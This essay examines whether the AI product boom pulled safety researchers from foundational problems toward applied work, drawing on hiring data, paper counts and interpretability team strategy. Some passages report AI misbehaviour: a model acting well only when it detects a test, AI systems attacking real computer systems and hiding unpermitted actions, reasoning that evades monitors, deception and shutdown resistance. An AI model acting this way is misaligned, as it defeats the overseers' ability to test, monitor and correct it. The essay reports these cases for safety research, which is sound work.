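| AI labs | 645 | 37% | Information security, 49% |
| Non-profits | 440 | 47% | Policy, 30% |
| Government | 386 | 48% | Policy, 55% |
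| Universities | 229 | 86% | Policy, 22% |

Labs advertised for researchers slightly less often than for software engineers, and less often than for security specialists. Information security, such as protecting a model from theft, is applied work by any definition, so the table supports the idea that labs mainly hire for applied safety. Still, the labs placed 239 advertisements for research, more than any other group of employers did.

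Whether this hiring takes people from foundational problems depends on who gets the jobs. The labs asked for research skills in only 52 of their 314 security job advertisements. The other 262 (83%) were for people who would probably never have worked on alignment theory. These people resemble the new class of practitioners that an audience member described at Schank's panel.

The research advertisements are harder to interpret, because the tag covers both alignment theory and studies of export controls. Zurek's figures also combine all three years, so they can't show whether the mix changed as products became more important. The board lists only jobs that 80,000 Hours thinks can reduce the largest risks from AI, so it leaves out most routine product work and makes the labs' hiring look less applied than it is.

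The number of job openings has risen. 80,000 Hours listed an average of 63 AI jobs a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, though its staff had also become better at finding them. Non-profits advertised the most jobs for nearly all of that time. Over the year before March 2025, 80,000 Hours found fewer safety jobs at OpenAI and more at Google DeepMind.

### Pay

The labs' pay advantage is clearest at the top. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for the most sought-after AI researchers drove pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Those offers were for leading machine-learning researchers in general, and few safety researchers are likely to have received anything similar.

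The evidence on pay for ordinary safety jobs is poor. The AI Market Pulse's *AI Safety Careers Guide* puts base salaries for red teaming at $140,000 to $230,000, and government salaries for the same work at $100,000 to $160,000. Senior staff at labs could earn $220,000 to $400,000, including bonuses and shares. The guide doesn't explain where its numbers come from or compare them with pay at non-profits or universities. If the base salaries are roughly right, they exceed government pay by about 40%, and shares account for much of the remaining difference.

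An employee's shares can be worth far more than their salary. In September 2026, Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. At that valuation, an employee who owned 0.001% of the company would have shares worth $20 million. The employee would have a strong reason to stay until they could sell the shares, but after that they might be free to take a badly paid job working on an open problem.

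### Teams that formed and dissolved

Foundational research inside a lab also depends on whether the company keeps a team for it. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to find out how to align systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI did not need to know this to sell ChatGPT. The company promised the team 20% of its computing power and hoped for a breakthrough within four years. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on a huge scale to work on alignment.

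Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to shiny products for years. According to 苗 (2026) in *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*, he also complained that computing power and other resources had gone to the product teams. If he was right, the promise had been broken within ten months.

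In September 2024, OpenAI created a smaller team called Mission Alignment under Joshua Achiam. It dissolved that team in February 2026 and sent the six members to research and product groups. In July, the company's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, and OpenAI merged safety with research under one vice-president, Mia Glaese, who had led alignment. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, described this as the latest in a long series of safety departures and disbanded teams.

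Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wanted the merger to involve safety staff earlier and more directly in important decisions about models, products and releases. He wrote that the company was training models much faster and releasing them more often, so coordinating safety work had become harder than ever. A spokesperson told Business Insider that good safety decisions require understanding what a model can do, and that good research decisions require understanding the safety consequences.

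These are sensible reasons if the aim is to make the next model safer. A separate team with no say over releases may produce good papers that nobody uses. But a researcher who has to advise on every release has less time for a problem that may take five years, and Chen's description suggests the releases will continue. The arrangement fits the model by Aghion and colleagues, in which a company gives its scientists less freedom as their work gets closer to a product.

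After leaving OpenAI, Leike set up the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which works on much the same questions as Superalignment did, including how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Andrea Vallone, who had founded OpenAI's model policy team, joined Alignment Science in January 2026 to work on how Claude should behave in unfamiliar situations. In June, Arthur Conmy left Google DeepMind for Anthropic because he wanted to align models during training.

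At Google DeepMind, one team handles safety training for the current Gemini models. A separate team, led by Rohin Shah, concentrates on severe harms from more advanced AI and avoids patching current products. Shah's team was recruiting for several posts in July 2026. Meta's superintelligence safety group was formed in 2025 and had five people in a count that year.

Superalignment's end was therefore a larger loss for OpenAI than for the field. Leike continued the same research at a competitor, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, whose only stated goal is to build a safe superintelligence. Counting only dissolved teams would overstate the damage to foundational work in 2024. The field's loss is harder to measure. The two leaders needed time to build new groups, and some of the people they left behind may have changed topics.

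### Why people left

Researchers have left frontier labs for several reasons, only some of which support the claim that products draw people away from open problems. The table lists five people whose departures are relevant to this claim.

| Person | Left | Reason given in public | Next employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | No criticism; praised its progress | Safe Superintelligence |
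| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Products came before safety | Anthropic |
| Johannes Heidecke | OpenAI, July 2026 | None reported | None reported |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic, August 2026 | Competition, too little outside oversight | METR |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Race to build superintelligence | None reported |

Leike's complaint matches the first premise closely, since he described a company moving resources from a foundational problem to products. The most publicized resignations of 2026 were about something else. Coxon had spent three years studying how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he was not a safety researcher who had been moved to a product team. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He thought that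 OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood it but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would be as careful.

Two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers publicly supported parts of his account without leaving the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, attributed the continued race to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Anthropic had also dropped a pledge to stop developing its models if it failed to control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

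Benton worked on Anthropic's safety team, under Hubinger for at least part of that time. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier lab to spend too little on safety, which is close to Leike's complaint. But Benton's main worry was that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. He left to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, mostly through evaluations. A researcher can therefore leave a company in protest at its priorities and still end up in applied work.

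The race these people describe is partly commercial, but it differs from ordinary pressure to ship a product. 苗 summarises a 2026 paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute in which each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building human-level AI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe. If the industry's total resources stay the same, dividing them among more companies pushes a larger share towards speed. Beyond a certain market size, companies keep racing even when the expected value of winning is negative. In this model, safety research of every kind loses out to building more capable systems, so the race doesn't explain a shift between guardrails and theory.

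Scarcity also gives researchers some power over their employers. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some of the company's researchers had criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers. An investor in the company thought that AI companies had to take safety seriously to keep their best people. Researchers could in principle also demand time for open problems, though Curi's examples are all about policy. Their power has limits, however, and OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

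A week later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) asked safety-minded employees to give up that influence. He addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He accepted that staying had advantages, above all access to information and resources that nobody outside has. But he argued that safety work at the labs was not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, and that it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

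Most of Bengio's case is about the risk of losing control of AI, but his remark about shipping models is a version of the complaint about products. He also had an interest in the outcome, since he was recruiting for his non-profit, LawZero. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and he wrote that it lacked time and people. The DARPA official whom Schank quoted had been in much the same position. Anyone who leaves a frontier lab to join Bengio will also lose access to the lab's unreleased models.

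## What safety researchers publish

Employers and job titles are a poor guide to what researchers study. Their papers allow a more direct test of the third premise, that a boom leads to less work on foundational problems than there would otherwise have been. The results depend heavily on how people count and sort the papers.

The mid-2026 tally of safety grants is part of a larger dataset on the history of the field. Its author recorded 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as grants, major publications and the founding of organisations. The author gave each event a year, a source and one of 18 research directions, and grouped the directions into families. The "foundations and strategy" family contains agent foundations, forecasting, research on how a machine could learn human values, and broad philosophical work on global risks.

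This family's share of events fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024 to mid-2026, but its events became about three times as frequent. There were six among the nine events of the first period, which lasted nine years, and about five among the 82 events, excluding grants, of the second, which lasted two and a half.

Even that increase may not be real. The author warns that the number of events depends on how much they collected, and they searched recent years in much more detail. A lack of events also doesn't mean that work has stopped. The last event for reward modelling, the research behind RLHF, is from 2017, but thousands of papers on RLHF and related methods have appeared since. The "foundations and strategy" family also leaves out interpretability, which many people would call foundational.

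### Which topics grew

The author also searched arXiv titles and abstracts for phrases connected with each direction. The table shows the number of papers found for two of them. The last row comes from one combined search for safety research, which counts each paper once.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and similar methods | 25 | 43 | 275 | 1,010 | 1,777 |
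| Mechanistic interpretability | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 |
| All safety research | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 |

The number of safety papers increased almost elevenfold in four years. Papers on RLHF increased 71-fold. Papers on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a neural network, increased 9.5-fold, nearly matching the growth of the whole field.

These numbers are sensitive to the choice of search phrases. The author at first included the word "interpretability" by itself, which brought in papers from all over machine learning, and removing it cut the count severalfold. Adding synonyms to other searches inflated the counts for some directions. The searches found almost no agent foundations papers from before 2024 because the name is recent, although the research is much older.

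A separate count covers 55,794 papers that the three leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts, excluding neighbouring subjects such as fairness. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026.

The count divides the safety papers into 17 topics, which the table groups by how well they fit the definitions of foundational and applied work. *Scalable oversight* is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for them to check. Safeguards include filters and defences against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules.

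| | Topics | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly foundational | Interpretability (657), scalable oversight (164), agent foundations (27) | 848 | 36% |
| Mainly applied | Red teaming (286), safeguards (199), tests for dangerous capabilities (55), monitoring (53) | 593 | 25% |
| Uncertain | Alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), other topics (132) | 887 | 38% |

Foundational work makes up between 36% and 75% of the papers, depending on how many of the uncertain ones are counted as foundational. The figure could be as low as 8% for someone who considers most interpretability papers too closely tied to particular models to count. This range is too wide to show which kind of work dominates.

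Adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to make a model fail, was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability, which addresses basic questions about neural networks, overtook it in 2023, just as companies were rushing to sell language models. This suggests that the boom did not draw researchers away from those questions.

Most of the growth came from outside the established safety field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of 954 were. Many of the new authors probably came from other parts of machine learning. Those who went straight into guardrail research did not leave a foundational problem in AI safety, though some may have left basic questions in other fields.

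Agent foundations accounts for about 1% of the safety papers, but conferences are a poor place to look for it. Researchers publish much of their safety work as preprints, reports and blog posts, and a mathematical argument about idealised agents may suit an online forum better than a machine-learning conference.

### Safety research before ChatGPT

Safety research was already mostly applied when chatbots became popular, at least in peer-reviewed journals and conferences. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers found by November 2023. They searched two large databases for AI papers that used words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", and followed references from 11 influential papers. They excluded work that had no clear safety motivation or applied only to a very specific use.

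The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction. About 10% of the papers (roughly 38) presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without testing them.

A proof is not necessarily foundational, since it may concern only one method of controlling a robot, and an experiment can answer a general question. Still, theory was clearly a small part of this literature. The chatbot boom can't explain much of this, because ChatGPT had come out less than a year before the search and peer review is slow. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out online forums and included few preprints, so they probably missed a good deal of theory.

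The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) defines safety even more broadly. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 English-language articles related to AI safety released between 2018 and 2023, an average of 7,500 a year. The combined arXiv search found only 890 in 2023. ETO trained a program to recognise anything commonly associated with safety or security, and acknowledges that the program sometimes selects the wrong articles.

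The annual number of these articles rose by 312% over the period, but they still made up only about 2% of AI research. In an earlier edition, ETO counted 31,270 articles between 2017 and 2022, also about 2% of AI research. Safety research therefore grew at about the same rate as AI research in general, and the sharp rise in its share at leading conferences came mostly after 2023. Research on language models may have grown faster. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports an 886% increase in annual output between 2019 and 2024, though the different dates make the two rates hard to compare.

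### What companies publish

If commercial work displaces foundational research, the effect should be clearest at companies that sell AI products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes only research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and assigns each paper to one category.

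Thirty-one papers were about making better use of human feedback, and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, most of them from Anthropic. Ten were about robustness and nine about safety evaluations. Only two concerned *safety by design*, which includes mathematical proofs that a system will behave in certain ways. None focused on risks from AI systems interacting with each other, or on how to use a model safely if it might be misaligned.

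The human-feedback category combines very different work. RLHF was already making chatbots more useful. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Debate is meant to help people judge questions they could not answer alone, but it was not ready for use in products. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods like RLHF because the benefits would be sooner and more certain.

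They also considered how each kind of research might affect a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulations and the usefulness of its models. Interpretability has some commercial value, since it can attract skilled staff and might help a company improve its models. Companies have less reason to study how to stop models from seeking power. For example, a system that manages a supply chain needs to make complex plans and pursue its objectives persistently, and reducing its tendency to seek power might make it worse at this.

 

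Delaney and colleagues found few or no papers in three areas: safety by design, interactions between AI systems, and *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as deceptiveness, to study it. They did not expect companies to have much more incentive to study these areas in the future, and thought that progress might be slow without outside funding or effort. Their prediction now looks too pessimistic about model organisms. In March 2025, Anthropic published an exercise in which investigators had to uncover a goal hidden in a model. Safety by design attracted outside money, including from ARIA's programme.

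Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a larger sample and reached a conclusion that goes against the complaint about products. They examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. A paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

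Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers covered high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. Just four papers in the collection addressed moderation and filtering. Strauss and colleagues therefore wanted more research on products that people already use, whereas Schank's successors in AI safety want less emphasis on those products.

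The disagreement is partly about what counts as alignment. Strauss and colleagues include RLHF and other fine-tuning, although much of that work makes a particular product more useful. The scarcity of papers on filters doesn't mean that companies neglect them, since a company can build a filter without writing a paper about it, and publishing the details might help people get past it.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Over time, the share about safety fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Anthropic may have started to publish more about products such as its programming tool, Claude Code, without doing less safety research.

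### Why counts mislead

Papers leave out much of the applied work. In its 2025 review of technical AI safety, Arb Research roughly estimated that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff worked on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a trained model to improve its output. Most large labs have teams that do this. The estimate is not far below the 604 technical staff in the 2025 count of the whole safety field, which included only 90 people at frontier labs. If these teams publish little, papers make the companies' work look more foundational than it is.

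Publication counts can also miss foundational work. Arb Research looked at every alignment paper on arXiv and every post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, but spent only about two hours on each entry. It acknowledged that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems clear enough to write a paper about. A researcher who spends two years trying to define a problem may produce nothing that any count would include.

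Theory tends to produce fewer papers even when it goes well. Suppose ten theorists each publish one paper every two years, while ten people who test jailbreaks each publish three a year. The theorists are half of the researchers but write only five of the 35 papers a year, or 14%. If the number of people testing jailbreaks doubled, the theorists' share would fall to 8%, even though all ten were still publishing at the same rate.

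The labels researchers give their work also change. RLHF began as safety research and became a standard way to train commercial models. Many of the 1,777 papers in 2025 therefore probably came from people who were not trying to solve a safety problem. Other researchers may call ordinary reliability work safety because the subject has become fashionable. In the 1980s, neural network researchers did the reverse and avoided the label "AI".

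Some research is never published. Strauss and colleagues found signs that the companies and universities in their sample published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. Competition may explain part of the decline. Delaney and colleagues thought that companies would be especially likely to withhold research on robustness, because attackers could use it, while interpretability research is relatively safe to publish. Interpretability may therefore make up a smaller share of the companies' research than of their published papers.

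### Does a safety benchmark measure safety?

A paper can also report progress on a safety benchmark when the model has only become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used that word for presenting general improvements as progress on safety. They proposed a way to check whether a benchmark makes this possible:

1. Collect the scores of many models on tests of general ability. For chat models, they used 26 models and 12 tests, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
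2. Combine each model's results into one capability score, with weights that capture as much as possible of the variation between models.
3. Rank the models by capability and by their results on the safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the rankings agree.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a value near 0 means they are barely related. The table gives an invented example with five models.

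| | A | B | C | D | E | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| Rank on first safety benchmark | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Rank on second safety benchmark | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.1 |

A company could probably improve its score on the first benchmark by training a more capable model, without doing any safety research. The second benchmark measures something other than capability, but it may not measure safety well.

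Ren and colleagues applied the test to two common measures of alignment with human preferences, counting any correlation with capability below 40% as low. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people choose between answers from two anonymous models. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these supposed measures of alignment were much like additional tests of ability.

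This is a good reason not to count every paper that improves such scores as safety research. It is weaker evidence about alignment itself, because people can prefer a model's answers without knowing what the model would do if it became more capable than they are, and neither benchmark tested that.

Newer results suggest that some kinds of safety depend much less on capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.08 between capability and jailbreak resistance across 21 recent models. When the paper adjusted for capability, differences between the companies that made the models accounted for more than half of the variation in their safety ranks. That share ranged from 41% to 69% when the analysis left out one company at a time. Companies' choices therefore seem to matter a great deal for jailbreak resistance.

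Defences against jailbreaks pass Ren and colleagues' test even though they are mostly applied work. The test can identify research that only makes models more capable, but it can't distinguish guardrails from foundational research. Many foundational questions also have no benchmark to apply the test to.

### Share, number and counterfactual

The evidence is mixed on whether foundational work's share of safety research has fallen. Agent foundations has become a tiny part of the safety literature, and the number of RLHF papers has grown much faster than the number on any foundational topic with a reliable count. But interpretability has grown about as fast as safety research overall on arXiv, and it became the largest safety topic at the leading conferences. The overall trend therefore depends mainly on whether interpretability counts as foundational.

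The number of safety papers has not generally fallen. Papers on mechanistic interpretability rose from 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, and conferences now publish research on scalable oversight, a problem that today's products don't require anyone to solve. Agent foundations is the likely exception, because its best-known research group closed, but the paper counts are too poor to measure any decline.

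Growth before the boom gives a rough estimate of how many interpretability papers would have been published without it. The annual number grew from 34 in 2020 to 81 in 2022, or about 54% a year. At that rate, there would have been about 300 in 2025, less than half the actual number. This suggests that the boom increased interpretability research, but two years of growth are a weak basis for a forecast, and language models have since made papers easier to write.

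The same comparison doesn't work for agent foundations, because there are fewer recorded events after 2021 and too few early papers to establish a trend.

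## Other reasons for the move to applied safety work

If product revenue explains the growth of applied safety work, the shift should have begun when the products began to sell. It should also have been largest at the companies selling them and small at organisations with nothing to sell. There are at least five other explanations, and most imply that the work changed at different times and places. The best-documented change was in interpretability, where two company teams gave up a foundational goal and published their reasons.

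### Two interpretability teams change course

Fully reverse-engineering a neural network would mean breaking it into parts people can understand and describing how those parts produce its behaviour. This is a foundational problem, and companies can sell models without solving it.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that its mechanistic interpretability team had stopped pursuing this goal over the previous year. The team now chooses an intermediate goal that should help make advanced AI safe, then a task on today's models that measures progress towards it. Researchers try the simplest methods first. When they explore something out of curiosity, they aim to check after about two weeks whether the work has been productive.

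The team's main example came from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction in that activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, it misbehaved about 8% of the time, so they had repaired the test without knowing much about how the model worked.

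A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic therefore wants tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

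Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey's team has worked a lot on finding out why. It has struggled to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but has had more success translating internal activity into words. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, although they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

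Neither team gave money as a reason. Google DeepMind's researchers denied that they were trying to prove their usefulness to Google, and pointed out that people outside the companies had argued for the same approach. The teams' own accounts are weak evidence, since employees would be unlikely to say publicly that commercial pressure had changed their research. Products can also create applied work without anyone receiving a better job offer. Anthropic has to investigate what Claude does to real systems partly because it has deployed Claude on them.

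### Short timelines

Someone who expects very capable AI within a few years has a reason to choose work that will be useful by then. Suppose a theory of alignment would take eight years to develop and be worth five times as much as a monitor that takes one year. If the theory has a 50% chance of arriving in time, it is worth 2.5 monitors on average, but at 10% it is worth only half a monitor. This calculation doesn't depend on the researcher's salary, so short timelines should affect non-profits and universities as much as companies.

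Google DeepMind's team gives some weight to this argument. Its members are uncertain when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, will arrive, but they think two to five years is likely enough that they particularly value work that would be useful in that period. They also think research makes faster progress with regular feedback, and they would recommend much the same approach if AGI were 20 years away.

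Changes in forecasts offer a rough test of how much short timelines mattered. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalled that short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In the second half of the year, forecasts moved to even later dates than before. Google DeepMind published its new approach in December 2025, when forecasts were at their longest for some time. If timelines were the main reason, the team should have been having second thoughts by then. But it had begun to change course earlier in the year, and a team can't reverse its plans every time forecasts change.

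The reasons Lindsey gave for his horizon of 6 to 18 months mostly concern problems that Anthropic already has. Those problems would need attention even if AI stopped improving, although such a short horizon can suggest that he is in a hurry.

Urgency can also lead people towards foundational work. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier written of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding how AI systems work before they become overwhelmingly powerful, and he saw the approach of powerful AI as a reason to pursue that understanding harder. Coefficient Giving likewise cited faster AI progress when it increased its spending in 2026, including on Resolution's theories of alignment. The effect of timelines on the choice between applied and foundational work therefore depends on how long people expect each to take.

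### Disappointing progress

Researchers may also leave a foundational problem because they have tried to solve it and failed. In that case, we would expect them to leave after poor results, whether or not their employer has a product, and some to return if the results improve.

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite another model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each item would correspond to something a person could recognise, such as a place or a grammatical feature. The team measured how accurately the dictionary reproduced the original activity. The accuracy improved, but they couldn't tell what the improvement meant. A perfect copy seemed unrealistic, and they didn't know how much error they could accept.

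When the team tried to use the dictionaries, detectors built from dictionary items mostly did no better than ordinary detectors on unfamiliar data, contrary to what the team had expected. The dictionaries were also poor at helping to remove knowledge from a model, though they were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the simple comparison of two prompts worked better than the dictionaries. When Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda, the head of the team, in July 2025, Nanda had already given up hope that the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models.

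University researchers have had similar doubts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular interpretability methods produce convincing explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made so many comparisons that some succeeded by chance.

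However, they propose improving the foundations. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against rival explanations. Disappointment alone doesn't determine whether researchers turn to applications or try to fix the basic science.

MIRI is a better test of the commercial explanation because it relied on donations and had no products to sell. In 2017 it began a new research programme, most of it unpublished. By the end of 2020, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, MIRI's leaders had concluded that the programme had largely failed, and they no longer wanted to make it their main effort.

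In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that MIRI would put policy and communications ahead of research and seek an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI. MIRI changed its priorities because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and because ChatGPT had made policymakers and the public more willing to discuss the danger. It ended most of its technical research that year.

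The boom therefore helps to explain when MIRI turned to policy, but not why it had lost faith in its research. MIRI's move reduced foundational research but added no one to applied safety work such as building guardrails.

There are already signs that interpretability researchers are returning to basic questions. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so unrelated concepts have to share them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that this view was largely a mistake, caused by flaws in the design of early networks and by weak tools.

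Cammarata, who works at the start-up Goodfire, made ordinary improvements to the design of that image network. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but after the changes 99% to 100% were. In a preliminary check of a modern language model, he estimated that about 90% of neuron responses had one main function and that only 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He calls his conclusion a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single function.

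If he is right, Google DeepMind and Anthropic gave up on full explanation shortly before it became more promising. Interest in his work also counts against the idea that companies value only applied safety research. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the work during talks about buying Goodfire or forming a partnership.

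### Better models to experiment on

Before large language models, researchers who wanted to know whether an AI would deceive its developers had little to study except thought experiments. Google DeepMind's team mentions deception, resistance to shutdown and awareness of being tested as behaviours that now appear in real models. Researchers had predicted awareness of testing for years, but nobody had observed it before 2025 except in minor forms. Researchers also know the right answer in advance when they study model organisms, such as the one with a hidden goal.

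If this explanation is right, the shift should follow access to good models. It began long before chatbots were a business. In *What just happened?*, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021 dates the turn towards practical, experimental alignment work to around OpenAI's founding in late 2015. RLHF began with simple behaviour in toy environments and later moved to language models.

According to the essay, some people at OpenAI wanted larger models partly for safety research. Dario Amodei, who worked there at the time, told a journalist in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. Geoffrey Irving recalled that his group had struggled to get models to follow instructions and then decided to make the models stronger.

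In 2021, OpenAI researchers were working on WebGPT, a model that could look things up on the internet. Some of them regarded it as an alignment project because a model that can check its facts might be more honest. The essay describes ChatGPT as a direct successor that used much of WebGPT's code and the same question-and-answer format. Applied alignment research that began before there was a chatbot market therefore helped create that market, which reverses part of the commercial explanation. People still disagree about how much human feedback contributed to ChatGPT's success.

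New models can help to answer basic questions as well as applied ones. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether single neurons were useful for detecting harmful text and finding hidden behaviour. A companion piece examined the more basic question of whether the neurons can be interpreted. Shone and Dunlap did this work on an Anthropic fellowship, but they used models that anyone can download, so many university groups could have done it too.

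Better research material helped much less with questions about agents that nobody has built, because a theorist can't run an experiment on an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. It would therefore attract people away from agent foundations and towards interpretability, even if every job paid the same. This explanation fits the paper counts better than a general move away from foundational problems does.

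### Rules that require tests

Governments and companies have created demand for safety tests by requiring them. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by red teaming. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted policies that tied decisions about their models to tests for dangerous abilities.

Such rules tend to favour work that someone can finish by a certain date over work such as a theory of alignment, which nobody could sensibly promise by a deadline. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set a goal for January 2027. It wanted an internal method of breaking through its filters for chemical and biological weapons that would do at least as well as all the outsiders who try to do so for rewards. It built an automated system, compared it with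 the results of those reward programmes between April and September, and declared the goal complete in October.

If rules were the main cause, growth should have come after 2023, mostly in testing, misuse prevention and security. It should also have reached the independent groups and government institutes that carry out tests. The grants and job advertisements fit this pattern fairly well. But rules don't explain why the two interpretability teams changed course, since neither named a legal requirement among its main reasons. They also don't explain why the safety literature was already applied in character before 2023.

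Rules also depend partly on the boom. Legislators had little reason to regulate chatbots before people used them, and a company may adopt a safety policy partly to reassure customers.

### Problems that give quick results

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, offered an explanation that doesn't depend on outside pressure. In a December 2024 post-mortem of the alignment field, he compared most of its researchers to a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He said they worked on easy problems instead of the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives. He largely took this for granted and tried to explain how it had come about.

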